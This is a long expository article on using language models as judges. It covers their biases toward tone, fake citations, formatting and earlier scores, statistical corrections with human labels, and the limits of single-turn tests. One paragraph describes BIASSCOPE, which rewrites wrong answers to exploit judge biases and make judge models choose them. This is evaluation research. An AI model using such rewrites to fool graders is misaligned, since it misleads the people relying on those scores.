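Zheng and colleagues' maths test showed that a wrong answer can mislead a judge that could have solved the problem alone, and that a reference answer usually prevents this. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude all had this weakness. Using reference answers adds little computation to a benchmark, because the judge has to solve each problem only once. With 100 questions and 20 assistants, that means 100 extra calls alongside 2,000 gradings. The main danger is a wrong reference, which would penalise every assistant that got the question right.

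Judges have since become much better at recognising correct answers. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of answers from JudgeBench, the set of hard questions on which GPT-4o did little better than guessing in 2024. Without a reference answer, Qwen3.5-27B, an open model small enough to run on one large graphics card, scored the correct answer higher in 88% of pairs. The older GPT-4o mini did so in 59%.

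### Tone, citations and formatting

Older judge models often favored worse replies because they sounded confident. Zhou and colleagues rewrote pairs of replies so that the worse one sounded confident and the better one did not. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 35% of its originally correct verdicts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, changed 6%.

Emotional tone still has a large effect. Lukassen and colleagues used answers to maths and science questions that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer had one of these tones, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 judge models reacted similarly. But the rewrites may have changed more than the tone. One angry answer to a question about car prices begins, "Do I have to spell it out for you?", and a user might reasonably prefer the calm reply.

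Citations can now count against a reply. Lukassen and colleagues added invented books, web addresses or quotations to one reply in each pair. The typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse reply had the fake citation, and fell to 41% when the better reply had it. The 2026 judge models were also less likely to choose the better reply when it had fake citations. This may be sound judgement, since the sources did not exist and some were implausible. A test with real citations could show whether it is.

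The experiment also has a weakness common to many bias tests. Zhou and colleagues always attached the citation to the worse reply, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned only 3% of its correct verdicts. A judge that ignored citations would do well on this test, but so would one that distrusted every citation, including real ones.

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's study. The judges compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, the markup that chat assistants use for headings, bold text and lists. Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the Markdown version over the plain one by 76 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4 by 68, and GPT-4o by only 10. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to give a precise human rate, but the gap is wide.

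Developers can use a short program to remove the formatting from both replies before judging them. This would be a mistake where the formatting is useful, as in a table that compares phone contracts. Asking the judge to reason step by step helped less, reducing Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for formatting from 76 points to 60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 68 to 49.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for the cause of such biases inside three open models. They recorded the models' internal states, the long lists of numbers computed while reading a reply, before and after adding cues such as a flattering attribution or a fake consensus. When a cue changed the score, it had also shifted the internal state in a characteristic direction. Adding that shift to the internal state for a reply without the cue reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it for a reply with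 the cue restored the original one. Random shifts of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. This shows how a cue changes the score, but not why training left the model sensitive to it. Developers can use the method only on models whose internal states they can access.

### Earlier scores and reversed scales

Developers often have a judge score a draft, send it back for revision and have the judge score the new version. If the old score is still in the prompt, it can influence the new one. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this with 20 texts that never changed. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with or without a note saying it was a revision and giving its supposed earlier score. The researchers picked that score at random from values below 4, the pass mark.

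The note lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score by 0.71 and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. Claude's pass rate for the texts also fell by 22 percentage points. Only one of the eight judges, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no clear effect.

Whether the prompt included an earlier score seemed to matter more than what that score was. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 had a 93% chance of giving a 5 when the prompt included no earlier score. When the prompt included one, it almost always gave a 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. It may have been responding to the information that the text had already failed. The note containing the score also gave the number of attempts, so the effect of the score can't be isolated.

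Telling the judge to disregard an earlier label or score had mixed results. When GPT-4.1 labelled marketing messages, a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the label. But when it scored summaries numerically, the warning did not reduce the effect of the earlier score, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt takes no extra work and removes the problem.

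A judge's score can also depend on which end of the scale is the good one. Kim and colleagues gave seven judges a rubric on which 5 meant excellent, then the same rubric with 1 as excellent. They converted each reversed score s back to the usual scale as 6 − s and compared it with the original. Because judges also vary when nothing changes, the researchers ran the original rubric twice:

direction effect = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

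Reversing the rating scale can change a judge model's scores. When GPT-4o mini scored a set of news summaries a second time, it gave the same score in 90% of cases on the normal scale but only 65% on the reversed scale, a drop of 25 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, the figure fell from 86% to 82%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the drop exceeded the two points allowed for noise in 30 of 35 combinations.

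Few developers would choose a scale on which 1 is best, and a judge that handles one badly may still be reliable on the normal scale. But averaging scores from the two scales brought the results closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, which suggests that the normal scale also introduces some error. Averaging doubles the cost of judging. It also produces fewer ties, because an average can take more values than a single score, and this may explain part of the improvement on tests where the judge must pick the better of two replies.

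### Older and newer judges on the same test

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases. They started with pairs of replies that people had compared. For most biases, a model removed a feature such as confidence or neat formatting from the better reply and added it to the worse one. The main measure is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the change. The last column below, calculated from their counts, also includes verdicts that changed from wrong to right.

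| Judge | All biases | Length | Formatting | Position | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.2% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 52.8% | −21.5 points |
| Prometheus-7B | 42.4% | 51.2% | 53.2% | 30.8% | −20.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.2% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% | −10.3 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 12.4% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 25.4% | −2.2 points |
| o4-mini | 12.3% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% | −4.5 points |
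| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% | 22.5% | 17.6% | 7.9% | −4.9 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% | −2.1 points |

The large models from 2025 are far less biased than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the main measure probably understates the difference. A judge that was inconsistent but unbiased would switch from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is a much clearer sign of bias.

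Prometheus-7B, which was trained specifically to judge replies, did worst on the main measure. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such training can teach a judge to rely on surface features. They reduced the biases, while largely preserving accuracy, by training judges on pairs in which the worse reply had the misleading feature.

The benchmark may be too easy for strong judges. To check that the rewriting had not made the worse reply better, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge most of the altered pairs again and dropped those where its verdict no longer matched the human label. This will also have removed correctly altered pairs that Gemini misjudged and that similar models might have misjudged too.

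*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for biases that nobody thought to include in a fixed list. A "teacher" model rewrites wrong answers to exploit a known bias, and the judge under test compares them with right answers. When the judge picks a wrong answer, it generates a long explanation of its choice. The teacher searches these explanations for signs of new biases, such as a preference for unusual information. It then rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench to exploit each candidate bias, and the program keeps the biases that raise the judge's error rate.

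The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. These counts are probably too high, because the search treated any increase in errors as confirmation of a bias, even an increase small enough to be chance. Lai and colleagues also used the method to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, on which four of five strong judges did no better than guessing. Carefully chosen surface changes can therefore cause errors even in judges that do well on the original questions.

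### Which remedies held up

In April 2026 Soumik compared several remedies on the same five judges, using a sample of 400 human-labelled comparisons from MT-Bench and 200 human-labelled pairs from LLMBar. People could call a tie in MT-Bench, while in each LLMBar pair one reply is clearly better and the other is only superficially appealing. The table shows how far each remedy changed agreement with the human labels, from the worst-affected judge to the best.

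| Remedy | Calls per pair | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in both orders | 2 | +0.7 to +4.7 points | −11.1 to −1.5 points |
| Score five criteria first | 1 | −1.0 to +2.2 points | −8.0 to +2.0 points |
| Reason step by step | 1 | +0.2 to +7.2 points | 0 to +13.0 points |
| All three together | 2 | −0.5 to +11.5 points | −13.0 to +4.0 points |

Step-by-step reasoning was the only remedy that never reduced agreement, and it needs no second call, though the judge has to write more. Combining all three remedies gave the largest gain on MT-Bench, 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4. It also made Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much cheaper model, the most accurate judge in the comparison, at 71%. Only the gains for these two judges remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

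Judging in both orders lowers scores on LLMBar because Soumik counted ties as wrong, on the grounds that every pair has a better reply. When a judge picks A in one order and B in the other, the result is a tie. One of those two verdicts must be right, so a single call would be right half of the time. If a tie earned half a point, the average score would be the same as for a single call. Judging in both orders is therefore mostly a way to find unreliable verdicts. That is useful on a leaderboard, but less so for a developer who has to choose one of the two replies.

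Higher agreement with people did not always mean less bias. The combined remedy brought Claude Sonnet 4 much closer to the human labels, but its preference for Markdown rose slightly, from 68 points to 73, which a developer checking only agreement would have missed.

### When length is part of the answer

All these tests assume that the feature they test is irrelevant to helpfulness, but users may care about length and tone. Someone who asks how to appeal against a parking fine may need a long answer, and someone who has just lost a job may want a kind one. In such cases, a judge should react to these features.

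Length control doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding. If an assistant wins on difficult instructions because its longer replies cover more, the regression may count some of those wins as an effect of length and remove them. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, concise replies still won only 41.9% of the time after the correction, which could mean that the correction was incomplete or that some of the replies left out something people needed. Judges can often distinguish useful detail from padding when they see the text. When Soumik paired a complete answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length, all five judges chose the complete one in at least 88% of cases.

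*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) attributes the problem to requests, which often don't indicate how long the reply should be. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for three sentences or three pages, depending on whether the person is reading on a phone or writing an article. The researchers therefore added a word limit to each AlpacaEval prompt. A reply over the limit lost automatically, and a judge compared the others with a baseline reply that was within it. One version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit 49% of the time and won 29% of comparisons, while Llama-3-70B broke it 10% of the time and won 39%. The test rewards an assistant for keeping to a stated limit, but most users don't state one, so it doesn't measure whether an assistant chooses a sensible length unprompted.

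A developer could also correct only for the part of a judge's preference that people don't share. In the earlier example, the judge's length coefficient was 0.6. If people's votes gave a coefficient of 0.2, the developer could keep that much of the length effect, and the win rate would be about 54%, compared with 50% at a coefficient of zero and 61% at 0.6. The developer would need enough human votes to estimate the coefficient, and the corrected score would still reward padding to the extent that voters mistake it for substance.

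## Can human labels correct a judge's scores?

Running a judge model on more prompts shrinks the random error in its average score but leaves any bias unchanged. Suppose people would call 60% of an assistant's replies good, but the judge passes 66%. After 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval (the margin for random error around the result) runs from about 57% to 75%, which includes the true figure. After 10,000 prompts it runs from 65% to 67%, so the result looks much more certain but is still six points too high.

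A developer can measure the bias by having people label some of the replies that the judge has scored. The developer can then use the judge's errors on those replies to correct its scores on the rest.

### Correcting a yes-or-no judge

Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical screening tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The correction uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good replies it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad replies it fails. Lee and colleagues treat the human verdict as the truth about which replies are good, and don't address disagreement between people.

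The replies that a judge passes are a mixture of good ones and bad ones that fooled it:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and 60 of an assistant's 100 replies are good. The judge passes 54 of the 60 good replies and 12 of the 40 bad ones, or 66% of all replies. The correction gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6, or 60%.

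This judge scores assistants too high when their true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. It also makes progress look smaller, since an assistant whose true rate rises by ten points gains only six on the judge's scale.

In practice the developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the labels, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 tests of this judge, each with 1,000 judged replies and 200 labelled ones. Confidence intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They also estimated the win rates of six models from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes on a tenth of the comparisons as labels. The corrected intervals were reliable, but at 18 to 27 points they were too wide to separate close competitors.

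### Each model needs its own error rates

Labels are expensive, so a developer may want to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every assistant. This works only if the rates are the same for every assistant. Suppose a second assistant also has a true rate of 60%, but its bad replies sound more convincing, so the judge's specificity falls to 0.5.

| | First model | Second model |
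|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Rate that the judge passes | 66% | 74% |
| Corrected with the first model's error rates | 60% | 73% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 60% | 60% |

If the developer reuses the first model's error rates, the correction divides a false gap of 8 points by 0.6, which widens it to 13. The developer therefore has to estimate error rates separately for each model.

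*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that even if a judge agrees with people on 85% of replies, the score it gives a model can be off by up to 15 points in either direction. If the judge overrates one model and underrates another, it can rank them wrongly even when their true scores are almost 30 points apart.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large judged their answers. Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Separate error rates removed this confident mistake but widened the interval to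 run from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

That interval is so wide because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11.

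Fiedler recommends comparing J across the models before sharing error rates, but similar values don't prove that sharing is safe. On maths questions the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J could have been chance, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A judge can also have the same J on two models but different biases. If its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.7 on one model, and 0.7 and 0.9 on the other, J is 0.6 for both. If both models have a true rate of 60%, the judge passes 66% of the first model's replies and 46% of the second model's.

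### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning system, in fields such as astronomy and ecology. The method makes no assumptions about how the system produces its predictions. For a judge model, the estimate is:

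true rate ≈ judge's average on unlabelled replies + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on labelled replies

Suppose people label 200 replies chosen at random and call 120 of them good, while the judge passes 132. The judge's pass rate is six percentage points too high on this sample. If it passes 66% of another 1,000 replies, the corrected estimate of the share that are good is 66 − 6 = 60%.

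Using the 200 human labels to correct the judge's scores gives a better estimate than averaging the labels alone only if the judge's errors vary less from reply to reply than the labels do. If the judge always scored exactly six points too high, a few labels would be enough to find the bias. But if its errors vary as much as the labels, estimating the bias is as hard as estimating the true rate directly.

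A later version, called PPI++, multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight λ, which the developer estimates from the data. When λ is 0 the method ignores the judge, and when λ is 1 it is the original method. With the best λ, the interval is never wider than the one from the labels alone, though a small sample may give a poor estimate of λ. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. For the judge in the example and 200 random labels, their formulas give these 95% margins of error:

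| Method | With 1,000 unlabelled replies | With unlimited unlabelled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | ±9.9 points | ±8.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.5 points | ±5.8 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±5.6 points | ±5.3 points |

The sensitivity and specificity correction does worse here than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same in practice when they tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models. With this correction, none of the judges beat labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, where the judging was easier, GPT-4.1-mini did beat labels alone. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than this older correction, and that for yes-or-no verdicts PPI++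 is as precise as the best possible method.

One advantage of the older correction is that it can still work when the labelled replies include a larger share of bad ones. Developers sometimes collect labels separately, and may add extra bad replies to study the judge's mistakes. If 50% of the labelled replies are good instead of 60%, the judge in the example overstates the share of good replies among them by ten points, and prediction-powered inference gives 56%. The older correction still gives the correct 60%, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

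Neither method can make up for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true difference was 4.8. Its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, did not include the true value.

### How many labels can a judge save?

When there are plenty of unlabelled replies, PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed by a share equal to the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. In the example, the correlation is 0.62, so using the judge saves about 39% of the labels. The 200 labels are as informative as about 325 would be without a judge.

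Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if it agrees with people no more often than the tested model's replies are good. Suppose a new assistant gives good replies to 90% of prompts. The judge in the earlier example, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would agree with people on 88% of the assistant's replies. Passing every reply would produce 90% agreement, so the judge's verdicts add little to what the developer would have guessed without them. Using the judge would reduce the number of labels needed by only 24%.

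This condition is meant to describe testing a new model that is better than any available judge. It is plausible for exam questions, where a judge that can't solve a problem can't reliably grade it either. It is less plausible where checking is easier than doing, as with a request to write a poem without the letter E. If a judge recognised 95% of good replies and 95% of bad ones, and 60% of all replies were good, it would reduce the number of human labels needed by 80%.

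The condition also rarely holds for win rates between closely matched models. If each model wins half the time, any judge better than chance agrees with people more than half the time, so the proof sets no limit, but the saving can still be small. If the judge also favours neither model, the correlation equals the agreement corrected for chance. GPT-4's 85% agreement on MT-Bench, excluding ties, would then correspond to a correlation of 0.70 and a saving of 49%. The 70% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found for closely matched models would correspond to a saving of only 16%.

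The proof also assumes that the human labels are yes-or-no verdicts on randomly chosen replies, and that the correction must be unbiased without any outside knowledge of the judge's errors. A developer who already knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity would need no new labels, but borrowing them from another model failed in Fiedler's tests. Sorting the prompts into groups and sampling from each group separately could in principle get around the limit, but when Dorner and colleagues tried this, the judge still rarely saved more than half of the labels for the leading models. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no increased the savings, but the limit of one half still holds for prediction-powered inference under a similar condition.

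On real data, most label savings were below the limit of one half, even where the proof did not apply. Dorner and colleagues used several leading models of 2024 as judges on MMLU. With yes-or-no verdicts, these judges saved more than half of the labels only when judging the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 saved close to half for some models but never more than half. With probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, Llama-3.1-405B saved slightly more than half when judging Llama-3-70B, which is about five points less accurate. Both judges and the models they test have become stronger since then, and the limit depends on the gap between them.

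In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) adapt the method to comparisons between two systems, using machine translation. For each sentence, they take the difference between the two systems' human scores and the difference between their automatic scores. The squared correlation between these differences gives the share of labels saved. An automatic score that consistently ran opposite to people's scores would save as many labels as one that matched them, because a negative λ would correct for the reversal. A developer can therefore choose a judge by how many labels it saves, even if another judge has higher agreement with people.

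### What a published score should include

Few developers make any of these corrections. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most systems for testing models treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on rough fixes such as averaging over several prompts. Fiedler proposes that anyone who publishes a judge's score should state whether it is raw or corrected, how many labels went into the correction, and whether the labels were shared across models. They should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals.

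A report should also state which kinds of randomness an interval covers. A margin based only on the number of prompts leaves out the uncertainty in the correction. In the example above, that margin would be ±2.9 points, while the real one is ±9.9. If the judge turns out to be poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for a correction that gives a more favourable number.

### When several ratings are defensible

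All these corrections assume that each reply has one right label. But one careful reader might call the five-sentence email to the landlord helpful because it is ready to send, and another might call it unhelpful because it doesn't mention the law. A single reader might find both verdicts reasonable.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing people to choose one answer when more than one is defensible can lead developers to the wrong judge. Suppose people find both "helpful" and "unhelpful" defensible for 30 of 100 replies, and choose "unhelpful" when they have to pick. Judge 1 is right on all 70 clear replies but chooses "helpful" for the other 30, so it agrees with people on 70%. Judge 2 chooses "unhelpful" for those 30 but gets 15 of the clear replies wrong, so it agrees on 85%. A developer who looked only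 at agreement would choose Judge 2, even though only Judge 2 made real mistakes.

The remedy is to let people tick every rating they consider reasonable. In tests on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models, judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using these multiple ratings. For yes-or-no questions, an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), suggests a simpler alternative: add a "maybe" option and tell people to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

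Prediction-powered inference has the same problem because it moves the judge's average towards the human labels. If 50 of the 100 replies are clearly helpful and 30 are doubtful, the corrected rate will be 50% when people label the doubtful ones unhelpful and 80% when they label them helpful. More labels would only make either figure more precise. It would be more informative to report that 50% were clearly helpful and another 30% were open to dispute.

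### Labels that record first impressions

A correction can remove only the biases that the labellers don't share. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a set of machine-written summaries in which people scored the longer ones higher. Correcting the judge for length made it worse at finding the summaries that people rated best. The scores alone can't show whether the longer summaries were better or people shared the judge's bias toward length.

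The same applies to any quality that readers can't see when they label a reply. In Liang and colleagues' staged shop, a judge perfectly corrected to match customers' first ratings would have scored the two chatbots nearly equally, although one led to much worse purchases. If most labellers prefer the stern letter with the 14-day deadline, a corrected judge will score it higher too, whether or not it gets the tenant's deposit back.

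The formulas work with any kind of label, including outcomes. A developer could follow up 200 tenants, record who got their money back, and use those results in place of the labellers' verdicts. But a judge that sees only the email has no information about the landlord, so its verdicts would probably correlate weakly with the outcomes. At a correlation of 0.3, using the judge would reduce the number of follow-ups needed by 9%.

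## When is a single-turn test enough?

Human labels can correct a judge model's scores, but in a single-turn test the judge still sees only the assistant's first reply. A single-turn test is enough if the assistants that write better first replies also do better later in a conversation.

### Why developers stop after one reply

Single-turn tests are cheap to run. Testing a new assistant on AlpacaEval takes 805 replies and 805 verdicts. If each request instead opened a conversation of five user messages and five replies, the assistant would write 4,025 replies and a simulated user would write 3,220 follow-up messages. Real users would cost even more, and Dubois and colleagues consider Chatbot Arena unusable for model development because it needs so many live human votes.

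In a single-turn test, every assistant also answers the same messages, which isn't true of live conversations. If one assistant asks the tenant where the flat is and another drafts the email straight away, the tenant will reply differently to each, and the rest of the two conversations will differ too. With single requests, a developer can compare two versions of an assistant request by request and repeat the same test a year later.

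A single-turn test doesn't depend on a simulated user. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service chats, the median message was 111 words long for simulated customers and 19 for real ones.

Finally, failures are much easier to diagnose in a single-turn test than in a longer conversation, because each can have happened in only one reply. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, models averaged 0.742 on single-turn tasks and 0.685 on multi-turn ones. The researchers could not say why. The longer tasks may have been harder, their rubrics may have demanded more, or the models' earlier replies may have made their later ones worse. Clinicians also labelled the conversations turn by turn, but their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.03, compared with 0.64 for their labels on the final turn. The researchers withdrew the turn-by-turn analysis.

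### How many chats end after one exchange

If most people ask one question and leave, a single-turn test covers most of what they do. Conversation logs partly support that premise, but the figures depend on where the logs come from.

WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for sharing them. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed it alongside logs from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) sampled conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected chats that users had shared through public links, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used study participants' ChatGPT histories.

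| Conversations | Length |
|---|---|
| WildChat, 2023–2025 | 82% have one exchange |
| compar:IA, 2024–2026 | 78% have one exchange |
| Bing Copilot, 2024 | mean of about 2.3 exchanges |
| Customer service | 24% have one user message; median of 3 |
| Publicly shared Perplexity chats | mean of 1.4 exchanges |
| Publicly shared ChatGPT chats | mean of 5.3 exchanges |
| Participants' ChatGPT histories | mean of about 6 turns |

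WildChat probably overstates the share of short chats. Hicke and Tomlinson found that many of its later prompts follow identical templates, for tasks such as translation, and resemble a program's requests more than a person's. Collections of shared chats may contain too few short ones, since people have little reason to publish a quick lookup.

Counting conversations also understates the share of replies that come from longer ones. The WildChat sample has 2.7 million conversations and 4.4 million replies, and about 2.2 million of the replies came from conversations with a single exchange. The 18% of conversations that continued past one exchange therefore contained about half of all replies, and a single-turn test covers only the first reply in each of those conversations.

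A short chat also doesn't show that the first reply was good enough. The tenant may leave because the email is ready to send or because it is useless, and the log looks the same in both cases. Delay also affects whether people continue. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling the wait for the first replies on compar:IA lowered the share of visitors who asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%.

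Conversation length varies with the task. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which uses WildChat data, found that conversations were longer when people wanted to learn something, get advice or reflect than when they wanted a single piece of output. A single-turn test is therefore more representative of translation or fact-finding than of tutoring.

### The match with Chatbot Arena

The best-known evidence for single-turn tests is that, in 2024, AlpacaEval with length control ranked 38 models in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena's voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This seems to show that 805 single requests can stand in for open-ended chat with real people.

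A rank correlation that high still leaves room for mistakes between neighbours. If d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings, and n is the number of models, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose AlpacaEval swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list of 38. Every model would be one place off, so Σd² would be 38 and ρ would be 0.996. That correlation is higher than the one Dubois and colleagues found, yet a developer comparing two neighbouring models would get the wrong answer about half the time.

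Arena's early votes also mostly concern single replies. Chiang and colleagues explain that visitors could keep chatting if they could not choose after the first reply, so the longer conversations included many in which the opening replies were hard to tell apart. Votes on compar:IA are similarly limited, as 83% of the 80,205 that Chen and colleagues used to study waiting times came from conversations with one exchange. AlpacaEval's match with Arena shows that a judge model can predict which first replies people prefer, but the votes included too few long conversations to test much else.

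More recent Arena data suggest that later turns can change the scores. In 2025 the site began letting visitors continue a conversation after voting, with a new pair of models each time. LMArena (2025), the company that ran the site, reported that about 70% of votes between April and July were the first in their session. When it also counted the later votes, scores fell for all the Gemini models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and rose for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

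Votes can also depend on things other than the text. From March 2026, when a visitor to compar:IA typed a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site randomly chose between a fresh answer and a stored one. Fresh answers appeared on screen as the model wrote them, over a median of 4.3 seconds, while stored ones took 0.3 seconds. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once, and voters more often called the instant versions superficial or incorrect. A judge model that reads only the text has the advantage of being unaffected by display speed. Because votes are affected by it, closer agreement with them isn't always an improvement.

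### The same requests, later in a conversation

A direct test gives an assistant the same request twice, once alone and once after an earlier conversation. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) did this with AlpacaEval's requests, placing up to seven related exchanges before each one. In one example, the user first asks about memorable game-winning plays in sports history, then asks for a commentator's description of the winning play in a championship final. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the earlier replies, so every assistant continued from the same text.

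GPT-4.1 compared each assistant's final replies with two baselines. The first was GPT-4 Turbo's replies to the same requests without the earlier conversation. This comparison controlled for length, so its score is directly comparable with AlpacaEval's. The second baseline was the assistant's own replies to the requests alone. A win rate below 50% against this baseline means that the earlier conversation made the assistant's replies worse, at least in GPT-4.1's judgement.

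The last column below applies the Bradley–Terry formula that Chatbot Arena uses to the first two scores. It gives the win rate each assistant would have against its own single-turn replies if both comparisons measured the same thing.

| Assistant | AlpacaEval | After earlier turns | Against own single-turn reply | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | 40.2% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 47.6% | 48% |
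| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 42.0% | 48% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6 | 67.7 | 48.5% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.0 | 68.2 | 41.1% | 50% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | 34.0% | 42% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | 53.2% | 49% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2 | 36.8 | 38.9% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7 | 26.3 | 36.5% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | 40.2% | 54% |

Against the fixed baseline, seven of the ten scores changed by less than three points. Only two neighbouring pairs swapped places in the ranking, and the models in each pair had been within two points of each other. A developer who wanted to know which of these assistants was stronger overall could have used the single-turn test.

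Yet later replies from nine of the ten models lost more often than not to the same model's single-turn replies. For GPT-5 Chat, this is consistent with the drop in its win rate from 88.5% for single-turn replies to 83.5% for later ones. Those rates correspond to odds of 7.7 to 1 and 5.1 to 1, so its later replies should win 5.1 / (5.1 + 7.7), or 40%, of comparisons with its single-turn replies. Near the top of the scale, a five-point drop is a larger loss of quality than it appears.

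Six of the assistants did between 5 and 14 points worse against themselves than the fixed-baseline scores imply. Length bias may explain part of this gap, because Graf and colleagues controlled for length only in the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo. If an assistant writes shorter replies once a conversation is under way, a judge that favours long replies will give it lower scores. A reply that builds on an earlier answer may also look incomplete beside one that had to stand alone. The results also come from single runs, so a change of a point or two means little.

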